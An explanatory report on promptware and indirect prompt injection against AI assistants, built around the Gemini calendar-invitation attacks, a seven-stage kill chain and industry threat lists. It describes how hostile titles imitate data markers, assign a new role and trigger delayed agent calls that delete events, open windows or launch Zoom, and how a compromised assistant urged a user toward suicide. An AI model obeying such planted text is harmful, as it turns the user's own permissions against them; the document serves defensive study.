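# Promptware attacks on AI assistants: how hostile text poisons context and memory, misuses tools and moves between applications

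## How an assistant can end up obeying a stranger's text

Promptware is text, an image or a sound recording that makes an AI assistant do what an attacker wants, with the permissions of the assistant's user. An assistant here is a product built on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It answers questions and also acts through connected services such as email, a calendar or the lights at home. An email or a meeting invitation can be enough for an attack, because the assistant reads it for the user and may follow instructions that the sender wrote into it. The attacker does not need to steal a password or install anything on the victim's phone.

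Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants in this way, using emails, shared files and calendar invitations. They tested the attacks on their own accounts, with results ranging from a deleted appointment to an opened window. They wrote their instructions largely in plain English and needed neither special hardware nor access to the model's internals. The attacks succeeded partly because of how language models handle text and partly because of how Google had built the product around the model.

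### What a language model receives

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. In an assistant, the context usually contains the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, including the user's latest message, and whatever the product has fetched to help with the answer, such as a web page or a list of appointments. The model uses this context to calculate which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the calculation. There is no separate channel for commands. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes every token as passing through the same attention mechanism, the calculation by which each position in the text draws on the others. That mechanism has no built-in way to distinguish an instruction to carry out from material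 to read.

Developers label passages in the context by source, such as the user or a web page, and train models to give some labels more authority than others. This helps, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as good engineering practice that falls short of "a hard security boundary".

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how far models fall short of separating text by source. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity, which label was in force. They then tested the classifier on text whose style contradicted its label. Its readings followed the style, so a passage that sounded like a user's message registered as one inside the model even when the label marked it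 as outside material. The readings also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the model confused the sources least and 70% where it confused them most.

Better training might narrow that gap. Whether it could ever close it is the question that Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to settle mathematically. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, and it uses one conversion table for everything, so the word "open" gets the same numbers in a developer's instruction as in a stranger's email. Later layers of the model mix in position and surrounding words, which can pull the two apart. Suppose that trusted and untrusted text are equally common and that someone must guess, from the model's internal representation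 alone, which kind a given piece is. The lowest error rate that any method can reach is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical spreads of representations and 1 if the spreads do not overlap at all. At 0 the guess is a coin toss. At 0.98 it is still wrong one time in a hundred, and an attacker can keep trying.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the spreads overlap in the later layers, which matter most. They argue against perfect prevention but do not estimate how often a well-trained model will fail. The theorem also does not apply, as they acknowledge, to designs that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders or let a program outside the model decide whether to act, but the Gemini assistants of early 2025 left that decision to the model.

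### The parts of the assistant

A model by itself only produces text. Many products turn that text into action through a design that *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) calls "plan and execute". The application gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, which are functions the assistant can call, such as finding a free hour or deleting a calendar event. The model breaks the request into small tasks and matches them to tools, and the application runs the tasks in order, feeding the result of each into the next. Programmers then don't have to foresee every request, but because the model's output determines what the application does, anyone who can steer the output can steer the application.

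Nassi and his co-authors found that Gemini used a more elaborate version of this design. One main model, the orchestrator (Gemini 2.0 Flash or 1.5 Pro, for example), talked to the user, planned the work and called on a set of agents, each with the tools for one service. The Gmail agent could read mail; the Calendar agent could list, create, change and delete events; and the Google Home agent could operate lights, thermostats, locks and other connected appliances. Android phones also had a Utilities agent, which according to Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* could open websites and apps, take photos, set alarms and restart the device.

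A user could call up one of these services by typing "@" and its name. Gemini also looked for a service that might help and automatically sent it the relevant parts of the conversation, as it still does. Google now calls these services "Connected Apps" and has added phone calls, WhatsApp messages and GitHub, a site where programmers store code.

Google had restricted the agents in two ways. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, so agents could not start one another. Each agent's working context also stayed private, and the orchestrator received only the agent's output.

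The assistant also had two kinds of memory. Conversation memory holds what has passed between user and assistant and lasts only for the current session. Permanent memory carries over to new sessions. It includes information from the user's files, emails and meetings, and a list of facts and preferences under the heading "Saved Info". Android Authority's *Gemini will now also remember free users' preferences* (2025) dates that feature to November 2024 for paying subscribers and to the end of February 2025 for everyone else, the month in which Nassi and colleagues reported their attacks to Google. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Always give me vegetarian recipes" as a typical entry. Users can add an entry on the settings page or by asking for it in a chat, so text in a conversation can change permanent memory.

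### One harmless request

Suppose a user opens a new conversation and asks, "what are my next events?" The question joins the developer's instructions in the orchestrator's context. The orchestrator selects and calls the Calendar agent, which runs the tool that fetches upcoming events. The tool returns a record of each event's time and title. The agent passes its output back to the orchestrator, which tells the user in ordinary sentences that the dentist is at three and the budget meeting is at four.

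Until the tool returned those records, the request had involved only text written by the user and Google. The records also contain event titles, and whoever sends an invitation writes its title. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only once the user has responded, depending on a setting that most people have probably never looked at. Under the most permissive setting, the fetched events can include a sentence written by a stranger. That sentence enters the Calendar agent's context, then the orchestrator's as part of the agent's output. The privacy restriction on agents does not stop it, because the restriction allows the agent's output through.

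A calendar event title such as "Budget meeting" has no effect, but one worded as an instruction places a command in the orchestrator's context from someone with no authority to give it. The orchestrator is the only component that can call every agent. The title also stays in conversation memory for the rest of the session, so it is still there when the user types "thanks". The calendar demonstrations exploited this.

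Email subjects and the names of shared files reach the model by the same path as event titles, and Nassi and colleagues warn that the name of a restaurant listed on Google Maps could too.

### Prompt injection and promptware

Security researchers named this weakness well before Gemini had agents. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was told to translate a passage into French but followed a contrary order in the passage instead. The next day Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Within days people were attacking a recruitment company's Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. They got it to reveal its own instructions and, in one case, to threaten the president.

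Those were direct prompt injections, in which the person typing to the system was the attacker. The harm was mostly embarrassment for the company that ran it. Indirect prompt injection puts the hostile instructions into content that the system will read for somebody else, so the user becomes the victim. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. Bing Chat could open in a sidebar of the Edge browser and read the page on screen, and they found that text invisible to the human reader could steer it. The attacker never touches the victim's system. Unlike direct injection, one poisoned page can reach every user whose assistant retrieves it.

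Greshake and colleagues compared reading untrusted text with running untrusted program code, and wrote that prompts could act as malware and spread by email. The term "PromptWare" came a year later, in August 2024, when Cohen and colleagues used it for an input that combines a jailbreak, which is wording that breaks down the model's trained refusals, with commands for the harmful activity itself. They tested it in a laboratory on applications they had built. One input trapped an email assistant in an endless loop that ran up costs, and another led a shop's chatbot to alter database tables, which could have given a customer unauthorised discounts.

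By the time of the Gemini study in August 2025, the definition of promptware had broadened to any text, image or audio input that behaves like malware by steering an application's language model while it runs. It no longer required jailbreaking, which makes sense for assistants. Opening a window is a routine job for a home agent, so an attacker may not have to overcome a refusal; the request is wrong only because of who made it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) likewise does not require jailbreaking for actions that a model would perform anyway. It excludes attacks that exploit ordinary programming flaws in an AI product, such as memory corruption, because they do not work through the model.

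"Promptware" has not replaced the older term, "prompt injection". Nassi co-wrote all three papers cited here that define promptware, while Google's reply to the Gemini study referred to "a novel prompt injection attack". Brodt and colleagues want to keep both terms, using "prompt injection" for the way in and "promptware" for the whole attack, including what it does once inside. This usage is more helpful because the same calendar title could lead to an insulting reply or a live video stream, depending on what follows.

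### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. Programs use the SQL language to query databases. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, so a visitor who enters SQL commands in place of a username can get the database to run them. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's input separately so that the database never treats the input as a command.

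Willison hoped in 2022 that language models would get the same two slots, one for instructions and one for input. One GPT-3 model already had both, but attacks placed in the input slot still worked. By April 2023 he thought the approach was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the models of the time.

The analogy with SQL injection is sound in that both attacks succeed because a system mixes trusted commands with untrusted input, but it is a poor guide to how prompt injection behaves or how to fix it. A database responds the same way each time it receives the same malicious string. A language model's output can vary, so it may ignore a planted instruction in testing and follow it a week later. SQL injection uses text, whereas a model that handles pictures and speech can also pick up instructions from an image or an audio clip, where a text filter will not find them. Brodt and colleagues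 describe the damage from SQL injection as largely confined to the database, while prompt injection can affect everything the application has permission to do. For Gemini in early 2025, that included the user's inbox and front-door lock, if the user had connected them.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, writes that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", so the model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Defences that train a model to favour instructions, or that highlight which passages are data, try to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in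 the way that SQL injection is. Filters that block known hostile phrases are the least effective defence, because an attacker can always find another wording.

David C suggests a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using its privileges. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but on this view a language model is "inherently confusable", so its designers should expect it to be fooled and limit what it can do. If the remaining risk would still be intolerable, a language model may be the wrong tool.

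This judgement applies to current models, and the separate encoders that Pant and colleagues describe might one day overturn it. But the history of SQL injection gives little reason to wait for them. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches, even though the flaw had a known and complete fix.

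## The five threat classes and the stages of an attack

Nassi and colleagues sort the possible attacks on Gemini into five classes, mainly by which part of the assistant or the phone the attacker can use.

Context poisoning places hostile instructions in one conversation, as a planted event title does. The other four classes all start this way.

Memory poisoning uses that foothold to make the assistant store something in its permanent memory. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already done this to Gemini's web application, and Nassi and colleagues cite his work rather than demonstrate the attack themselves.

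In tool misuse, the agent that reads the hostile text uses its own tools against the user, as when the Calendar agent reads a title and then deletes an appointment. In automatic agent invocation, the text triggers a different agent, so a calendar title can cause the lights to be switched on or off. Google's ban on agents starting one another did not prevent this, because the planted text reached the orchestrator and took effect when the user sent their next ordinary message, a technique called delayed invocation. Automatic app invocation uses the Utilities agent to open another application on the phone, such as Zoom or the web browser, and exploits whatever permissions that application has. It works only on Android, because it relies on the operating system letting the assistant launch apps.

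| Class | What it needs first | What it adds to the attacker's reach | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context poisoning | The assistant reads hostile text for its user | Influence over the assistant's replies | Until the conversation ends |
| Memory poisoning | Context poisoning, and a memory that a conversation can change | Influence over later conversations | Until someone removes the stored entry |
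| Tool misuse | Context poisoning through an agent that has useful tools | The tools of the agent that read the text | The instruction ends with the conversation, but a deleted event stays deleted |
| Automatic agent invocation | Context poisoning that reaches the orchestrator | The tools of the assistant's other agents | The instruction ends with the conversation, but a window stays open until someone closes it |
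| Automatic app invocation | Context poisoning, then a call to the Utilities agent on an Android phone | Other installed apps and their permissions | The instruction ends with the conversation, but nobody can recall data already sent |

The classes overlap. Nassi and colleagues call automatic agent invocation "a form of tool misuse", and each app they launched first required a call to the Utilities agent. In their summary table, they give the deleted calendar event as the example of tool misuse but describe the method as automatic agent invocation. The 14 scenarios are also unevenly spread, with six that involve launching an app and only one that is tool misuse in the narrow sense.

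Even so, the distinctions help users decide what to connect to the assistant. Disconnecting Google Home protects the windows and the boiler, but a hostile invitation can still make the assistant delete appointments.

### The seven-stage kill chain

The five classes describe what an attacker can reach, while a "kill chain" lists the steps an intruder goes through. The defence company Lockheed Martin published the best-known one for computer intrusions in 2011. The idea is that defenders who miss one step can still stop the attack at a later one.

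Nassi, Schneier and Brodt adapted it to language models in a paper dated 14 January 2026, dividing an attack into five stages. Feldman joined them for the 10 February version, which has seven stages because it adds reconnaissance and makes command and control a separate stage. The January version had treated command and control as an advanced form of persistence.

The chain begins with *initial access*, when hostile text enters the model's context. If the model would otherwise refuse the text's instructions, the next stage is *privilege escalation*, which in this scheme means jailbreaking the model.

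*Reconnaissance* gets the model to reveal what it can reach, such as connected services, stored data and tools. A conventional intruder usually does this before breaking in, but here it happens afterwards because the compromised model is the source of the information. As Brodt and colleagues explain on the website Lawfare, the attack can then choose its next step without alerting the victim.

*Persistence* keeps the hostile text available for later use. Brodt and colleagues divide it into two types. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the text is stored in a mailbox, a calendar or a document store and takes effect only if the assistant fetches it, which becomes less likely as newer material pushes it down the search results. In retrieval-independent persistence, the text is in the assistant's permanent memory, so every new conversation includes it.

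*Command and control* lets the attacker change what a compromised assistant does. The stored text makes the assistant fetch new instructions from a page the attacker can edit, so an assistant that steals email one week could send phishing messages the next.

*Lateral movement* is the spread of the attack beyond its entry point. Hostile text can copy itself into outgoing messages, use the assistant's permissions to reach other apps, or travel along a company's data flows, for example from a customer's support ticket into the software developers' task list. *Actions on objective* are the steps that achieve the attacker's goal, such as stealing files or money.

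Every attack needs a way in and a result, but the stages between them are optional. Command and control, which many attacks never need, depends on persistence because something has to keep sending the assistant back for instructions. Lateral movement can happen within a single conversation. Brodt and colleagues accept that attackers may skip stages, merge them or run several at once, so the word "chain" suggests a stricter order than the researchers intend.

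Set against these stages, the five classes leave gaps:

| Stage | Can an attack do without it? | Corresponding class |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | No | Context poisoning |
| Privilege escalation | Yes, if the model would act anyway | None |
| Reconnaissance | Yes | None |
| Persistence | Yes | Memory poisoning |
| Command and control | Yes | None |
| Lateral movement | Yes | Automatic agent invocation and automatic app invocation |
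| Actions on objective | No | Tool misuse, and the harmful results of the other classes |

The 2025 study and the 2026 scheme classify a hostile event title that stays in the calendar differently, though both descriptions are accurate. The 2025 study treats it as context poisoning, which Nassi and colleagues describe as transient because its effect ends with the session. The 2026 scheme adds a stage for it, retrieval-dependent persistence, because the assistant may fetch the title again in a later session.

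### Two meanings of "privilege escalation"

In ordinary computing, privilege escalation means moving from a limited account to a more powerful one, such as an administrator's. Nassi and colleagues use the term in a similar sense in their 2025 study. They write that an attacker escalates privileges by going from the Calendar agent to the Home agent, or from Gemini's agents to an installed app, because each move gives the attacker permissions that the first agent lacked.

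Brodt and colleagues use the term differently, to describe how jailbreaking changes the model's willingness to act. They call the step from the calendar to the Home agent lateral movement.

Even the 2026 usage is not strict, because it also covers delayed invocation, which gets around a limit developers placed on calling agents and can work without bypassing the model's refusals.

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) distinguishes two things that security writers have called by the same term. "Alignment bypass" defeats a model's refusals, and "capability abuse" directs an assistant to use permissions it already has. An attack may need both or neither. Using a persona to get a chatbot to write forbidden material is mostly alignment bypass. McHugh's example of capability abuse is the calendar invitation that reached the home devices and Zoom.

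The two need different defenses. More refusal training may stop a jailbreak, but it does little against a routine request such as opening a window. Removing the assistant's control of the window, or having it ask the user first, would help.

### The survey of 36 cases

Brodt and colleagues used the seven stages to classify 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Their counts are as follows:

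| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 |

No case reached six stages. The table shows 22 cases with four or more stages, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as at least 21. Data theft was the most common objective.

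Only two cases achieved command and control through prompts alone, one against ChatGPT in October 2024 and one against Microsoft Copilot in January 2026. In the Copilot case, the foothold lasted only for the session. Several other attackers gained remote control by having the assistant run ordinary malware, which then handled the connection. Brodt and colleagues do not count these cases because the attackers used the language model only to get in.

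They conclude that attacks have progressed from two or three stages to "routinely" four or more. The table supports a change between 2023 and 2024, when the average rose from 2.7 stages to 3.8, but 2023 contributes just three cases. The average then barely changed, reaching 4.0 in the last period. The share of cases with at least four stages rose from 7 of 12 in 2024 to 15 of 21 in the last period, but it would have fallen if two more of the 2024 cases had reached four.

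The choice of cases is a further difficulty. Brodt and colleagues picked prominent ones, and most are demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to show the longest chain they can build. An attack that uses a calendar to open a window is also more likely to become prominent than one that inserts an advertisement into a summary. Failed attacks rarely appear. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a label for papers that organise a field), Damianakis and Psounis (2026) gathered more than 440,000 attack instructions from public datasets. In two public competitions included in that collection, only about 2% of the distinct entries achieved their goal.

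An attack from outside the laboratory can be much cruder. McHugh describes a malware prototype that someone uploaded anonymously to the scanning service VirusTotal in June 2025. It contained an instruction for any AI model analysing the file to report that it had found no malware. The attack did not persist or attempt to spread, and the security firm Check Point found that the instruction did not work on the models it tested. Both this single sample and a collection of conference demonstrations are weak evidence about criminals in general.

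The counting rules also inflate the totals. A hostile email or invitation can count as persistence simply because it stays where it landed, so a single message may count as both initial access and persistence. The Gemini attack that started Zoom reaches five stages this way, and would otherwise have four. The January version of the paper lists seven attacks that it treats as complete chains, and persistence takes this weaker form in five of them. A hostile title that remains in the calendar can still trigger the attack again whenever the user asks about the week ahead, but this persistence results from the delivery method and requires no extra skill from the attacker.

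Lateral movement is harder to achieve by accident, and it best supports the claim. It appears in none of the three cases from 2023, 3 of the 12 from 2024 and 8 of the 21 since. Even so, attackers may not have become more sophisticated. The chatbots of early 2023 had few other services to move into, while later assistants could open apps, read mail and run code. Brodt and colleagues themselves connect the wider range of outcomes to the products' growing permissions.

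A separate survey, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), describes a different trend, a shift from direct, visible commands to stealthier instructions planted in material that an agent reads. An attack can become stealthier without gaining a stage. The two accounts are compatible, but neither measures how complex attacks on ordinary users have become.

The 36 cases establish that attacks with four or five stages work against real products and that researchers have been producing them since 2024. Developers can plan for these attacks on that basis, even without evidence of an upward trend.

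### The dispute over the malware comparison

Two days after the January version appeared, the security company Kodem published a critical review, *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026). Kodem accepts the central point that prompt injection only gives attackers a way in and that the damage depends on what follows. It mainly objects that talk of malware and jailbreaks directs attention to the hostile text, when the design of the surrounding system decides how much harm the text can do.

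Unlike conventional malware, promptware contains no executable file. Whether it persists is often a matter of chance, and it spreads only between systems that people have connected in a way that lets it through. According to Kodem, the real privilege boundary is therefore outside the model, in each tool's permissions, the checks on what the orchestrator may do, and the points where a person must approve an action. Many serious failures need no jailbreak, so a company that responds by training its model to refuse more may not fix the actual weakness.

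Kodem sells software that enforces rules on AI agents, and its conclusion suits its business, but the argument holds regardless. A stranger's text can make an assistant open a window only if the assistant has access to the window.

Brodt and colleagues had already answered part of this in the January paper. They offer their model as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy" and do not claim that it captures every attack. They also consider design, tying the severity of an attack to the tools an application can use, the scope of its permissions and how much it does without the user's approval. Both sides give similar practical advice, which is to assume that hostile text will get in and to limit what it can do from there.

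Kodem also objects that the scheme has no rules for assigning stages, and asks whether two analysts would classify the same incident in the same way. This objection is harder to answer, and the authors' own papers give reason to doubt that they would. For Rehberger's demonstration against Claude Computer Use, a tool that lets Anthropic's model operate a computer, the January table fills in all five of the scheme's stages. The February version calls the same attack a four-stage chain, although the scheme had seven stages by then. The authors may have had good reasons for the change, but readers cannot reconstruct them without written rules.

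Loose labels matter less when the model is used as an aid to thinking. A security team working through the seven stages will probably notice something it had overlooked, even if its members disagree about the labels. But labels must stay fixed for a count of stages to show an increase over three years, so this defence supports the model better than the reported trend.

McHugh supplies some of the missing rules, with seven components to record for each attack and tests for telling the components apart. The "carrier", for instance, is text that would look like normal work if the malicious instruction were removed, and "concealment" is text that someone has hidden or disguised. McHugh expects analysts to keep disagreeing about where one of an attacker's aims ends and the next begins.

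Kodem had also complained that the five-stage model left out reconnaissance. The February version includes it but defines it differently. Kodem meant the work before an attack, such as choosing a target and tuning the text so that the victim's system will retrieve it. Brodt and colleagues mean the questions put to the model after entry, so the chain still leaves out preparation before the first message.

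### The OWASP and MITRE lists

Companies are more likely to come across these threats in lists from two non-profit organisations. One of them, OWASP, publishes rankings of software risks, including a top ten for "agentic applications". Here, an agent is a whole AI system that acts with some independence, not one of Gemini's components. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, gives the ten categories: goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents.

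Several of these resemble the five classes without matching them. OWASP groups memory and context poisoning in one category, which Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* defines as covering document stores, memory and the context itself. The category therefore doesn't distinguish attacks that end with the conversation from those that persist into later ones. OWASP's tool misuse category is broader than the Gemini study's. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, it includes misuse caused by ambiguous prompts or excessive permissions, so it can happen without an attacker. Identity and privilege abuse, which concerns inherited credentials and access, is close to privilege escalation in the 2025 sense and has little to do with jailbreaking.

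MITRE's ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It organises attacks by what the attacker is trying to do, so it is closer to the kill chain than to OWASP's ranking. McHugh recommends using ATLAS's vocabulary for the AI part of an attack, and that of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue, where the attack ends in a conventional target such as a database.

Another "SoK" paper, *SoK* (2026), models five common paths that attacks take through AI agents, including from one tool to another and from one agent to another. These paths are similar to the Gemini classes, and the paper links its categories to both OWASP and ATLAS.

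Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 earlier classifications and sets of labels. They found that the schemes from OWASP, MITRE and the US standards institute NIST have little in common beyond the division between direct and indirect injection. The Gemini study classifies the invitation that started a Zoom stream as automatic app invocation, while the 2026 survey describes it as a five-stage chain. Under OWASP it would probably count as both goal hijack and tool misuse. An organisation that adds up incidents from reports using different schemes can easily count one attack two or three times.

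## Poisoning a single conversation

An attacker can poison a conversation with Gemini by sharing an email, an invitation or a document with the victim. When the victim asks an ordinary question, such as what meetings are coming up, an agent fetches the attacker's item along with the genuine ones. The item's title then enters the orchestrator's context, where the model may treat it as an instruction even if the victim has never opened the item.

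Nassi and colleagues put their instructions in short fields that a sender controls, mainly event titles and email subject lines. Other researchers have used longer fields. The security company Miggo placed a prompt in an invitation's description, which Gemini also read when it summarised a schedule, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). SC Media's *Gemini for Workspace susceptible to indirect prompt injection, researchers say* reports that HiddenLayer, another security company, tried placing prompts in the text of emails and shared documents. After Google strengthened its defences against the calendar attacks, SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) described another route, through notifications from messaging apps.

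### How the titles were built

Each hostile title began with imitations of the markers that close a block of fetched data, so that the text after them seemed to come from outside the calendar. That text was presented as instructions. In most titles, it included a claim that the user had asked Gemini to take on a new role, such as investment adviser, and a description of what that role required. The title also specified when Gemini should act, often at the user's next polite reply.

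Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can outweigh its label inside a model, so an imitation may not have to match the product's real markers exactly. Contestants in a large public competition used the same devices. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses their entries, lists overwriting the assistant's persona and impersonating the user or another trusted party among their strategies.

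The victim may not see such a title, though someone who did might well delete it because it looks nothing like a meeting. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* explains that the list on screen showed only five events and hid the rest behind a "Show more" button, while Gemini read them all.

### What the attacker needs

Nassi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the victim's email address and can send something to it. The attacker needs a laptop and less than a day of preparation, but no expertise in machine learning. The researchers rate the necessary skill on their own scale as "proficient", the level of someone with a computing degree, rather than "layman". Reusing a title that already works would presumably take less skill.

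The researchers imagine attackers such as a burglar who wants a window open, a marketer, an obsessive fan, and a boss or spouse who wants to know where the victim is. They call the attacks "targeted" because the attacker chooses both the victim and the outcome in advance. Even so, an attacker could send the same invitation to a thousand addresses with hardly any extra work.

Security researchers often grade attacks by how much the victim has to do. A "one-click" attack needs a single action, such as following a link, and a "zero-click" attack needs none. Nassi and colleagues call theirs a "1/2-click" attack. The victim has to ask about meetings or emails, but most people check these several times a day, so the attacker can rely on it happening without tricking them.

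The label captures a real difference from ordinary phishing, because asking about tomorrow's meetings is not a mistake that user training could correct. It also slightly overstates the attacker's reach. People may check their calendars many times a day, but only a check made through the assistant triggers the attack, and Nassi and colleagues give no figures for how many people ask Gemini instead of looking at the calendar themselves.

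### Which invitations reach the calendar

An invitation can have an effect through the Calendar agent only once it is on the calendar, and the user's settings determine when it is added. With "From everyone", any invitation sent to the user's address appears automatically. With "Only if the sender is known", an invitation from an unknown sender arrives as an email and is added to the calendar only if the user responds. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* defines a known sender as someone who is in the user's contacts, is in the same organisation, or has interacted with the user before. The strictest option keeps every invitation off the calendar until the user responds to the email.

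Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) introduced the middle option to reduce spam, well before Gemini could read a calendar. How many people it protects depends largely on the default, and the sources disagree about what that is. The 2022 announcement gave administrators the default as showing invitations from everyone. *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, thenote.app's summary of a change that Google began introducing in August 2026, still gives "From everyone" as the starting point for organisations. But Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, a help page that the scheduling company updated in September 2026, describes a default that adds events only from people the user has dealt with before. Both could be right if personal accounts now start with a stricter setting than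 organisations' accounts, but Google's help page for users does not give a default.

Mount Holyoke College switched its members' default to known senders in December 2025, according to its *Manage Google Calendar to block spam*. Brown University made the same change. Grossi (2026), in *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators*, attributes Brown's decision to a worldwide rise in "calendar phishing", in which scammers place events with malicious links on people's calendars. Brown was protecting human readers, but the setting also keeps strangers' text away from an assistant. Users at both institutions can switch back, but the August 2026 change lets administrators remove options from the menu.

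Nassi and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt that these settings would stop most attacks. Most users probably keep the default and may not know that it carries a risk. Some of the most likely attackers, such as a spouse, a colleague or a former friend, are already known senders. Google also warns that the middle option may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which could discourage people from choosing it.

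The reply about known senders is the most convincing, because a setting that filters out strangers cannot stop someone the user already knows. The reply about defaults is an assumption, since the researchers did not count how many accounts used each setting, and it has become weaker wherever an institution has changed the default. The worry about contacts may deter a few people, but there is no evidence of how many.

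The setting covers only one route, which is a stronger reason for caution. An invitation kept off the calendar still reaches the inbox, and Nassi and colleagues also carried out attacks through email subject lines. A user who keeps unknown invitations off the calendar may still let a stranger's text into the conversation by asking Gemini to go through the latest mail.

### Abuse, spam and phishing

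The mildest attacks on Gemini changed only what it told the user. In one demonstration, the researchers asked Google Assistant about upcoming meetings. Instead of its usual introduction, it read out a speech planted in a calendar invitation. The assistant gave the user a false medical diagnosis, said that it and the user's family hated the user, and urged the user to commit suicide. The attack required no tool beyond the one that fetched the calendar events.

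The second demonstration produced an advertisement. Gemini read out the events normally, but when the user thanked it, it recommended investing in a project on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and supplied a link. Waiting for the user's reply was an example of delayed invocation. The invitation's title contained an instruction for Gemini to repeat the recommendation in every later reply, so it could have affected the whole conversation.

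The third outcome in this class is phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into handing over passwords or card numbers. Nassi and colleagues list it among the 14 scenarios they say they demonstrated, but they describe no separate test of it. They argue that an attacker could replace the Kickstarter link with a link to a fraudulent website, which is a small change because Gemini had already shown a link of the attacker's choosing. The victim would still have to follow the link and type in the details, and nobody in the study did so. The researchers allow for this by rating phishing "likely" and every other attack "very likely".

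Later work supports the extension. Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025) reported a weakness that could be used for phishing, and SafeBreach lists phishing among the results of its notification attacks.

The paper is inconsistent about how the hostile text arrived. The main text attributes every demonstration of context poisoning to the title of a calendar invitation, but the summary table lists a Google Doc as the source for all three outcomes. The calendar is almost certainly correct, mainly because the paper labels the abuse and spam prompts as invitation titles, and their imitation markers refer to the end of a list of events. Nassi, Cohen and Yair also state on the project's website that they demonstrated all the attacks through a calendar invitation. That statement is too broad, because the paper describes using an email to steal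 email subjects. The website also swaps the captions of the abuse and spam prompts.

The error matters for the claim about entry routes. Nassi and colleagues say their attacks used invitations, emails and shared documents. They describe individual attacks through invitations and emails in detail, but apart from the doubtful entries in the table, they don't link any particular attack of their own to a shared document. HiddenLayer's tests make the document route plausible for Gemini, but the study by Nassi and colleagues is much better evidence for the calendar and email routes than for documents.

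### Why people may believe the assistant

Nassi and colleagues argue that people are wary of links in text messages and emails but regard Google's assistant as reliable, so they may enter details on a phishing website that it recommends. An email also shows the sender's address, and the mail service may have moved it to the spam folder. When the assistant repeats the same words in its own voice, the listener gets neither clue.

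Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, give a psychological explanation. People inspect an unexpected email, but they treat an assistant as someone to whom they have given a job, and they mostly want to know whether the job is done. Li and colleagues built a simulated workplace and gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing the best job applicant, with the help of a compromised agent. Only 8.6% noticed that anything was wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Yet 97% trusted AI agents, and about three quarters felt confident that they could spot the risks. Technical experts did worse than others in some of the tasks.

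Five of the nine scenarios involved corrupted information from outside, which resembles context poisoning. The other four attacked the agent's memory or its tools, so the 8.6% figure covers more than context poisoning.

A much smaller experiment tested whether people would act on bad advice. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people to set up a work computer with the help of a security chatbot. The chatbot gave sound advice for three tasks. The researchers then secretly replaced its model with one they had trained to give harmful advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. Participants were most suspicious of advice that contradicted what they already knew, such as leaving a disk unencrypted, and more accepting when the false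 explanation sounded sensible.

Those numbers probably overstate how gullible people are. Participants could not check the advice online, and for some tasks they were instructed to act on the chatbot's recommendations. The advice also came from a retrained model rather than an injected prompt, although participants could not have known the difference.

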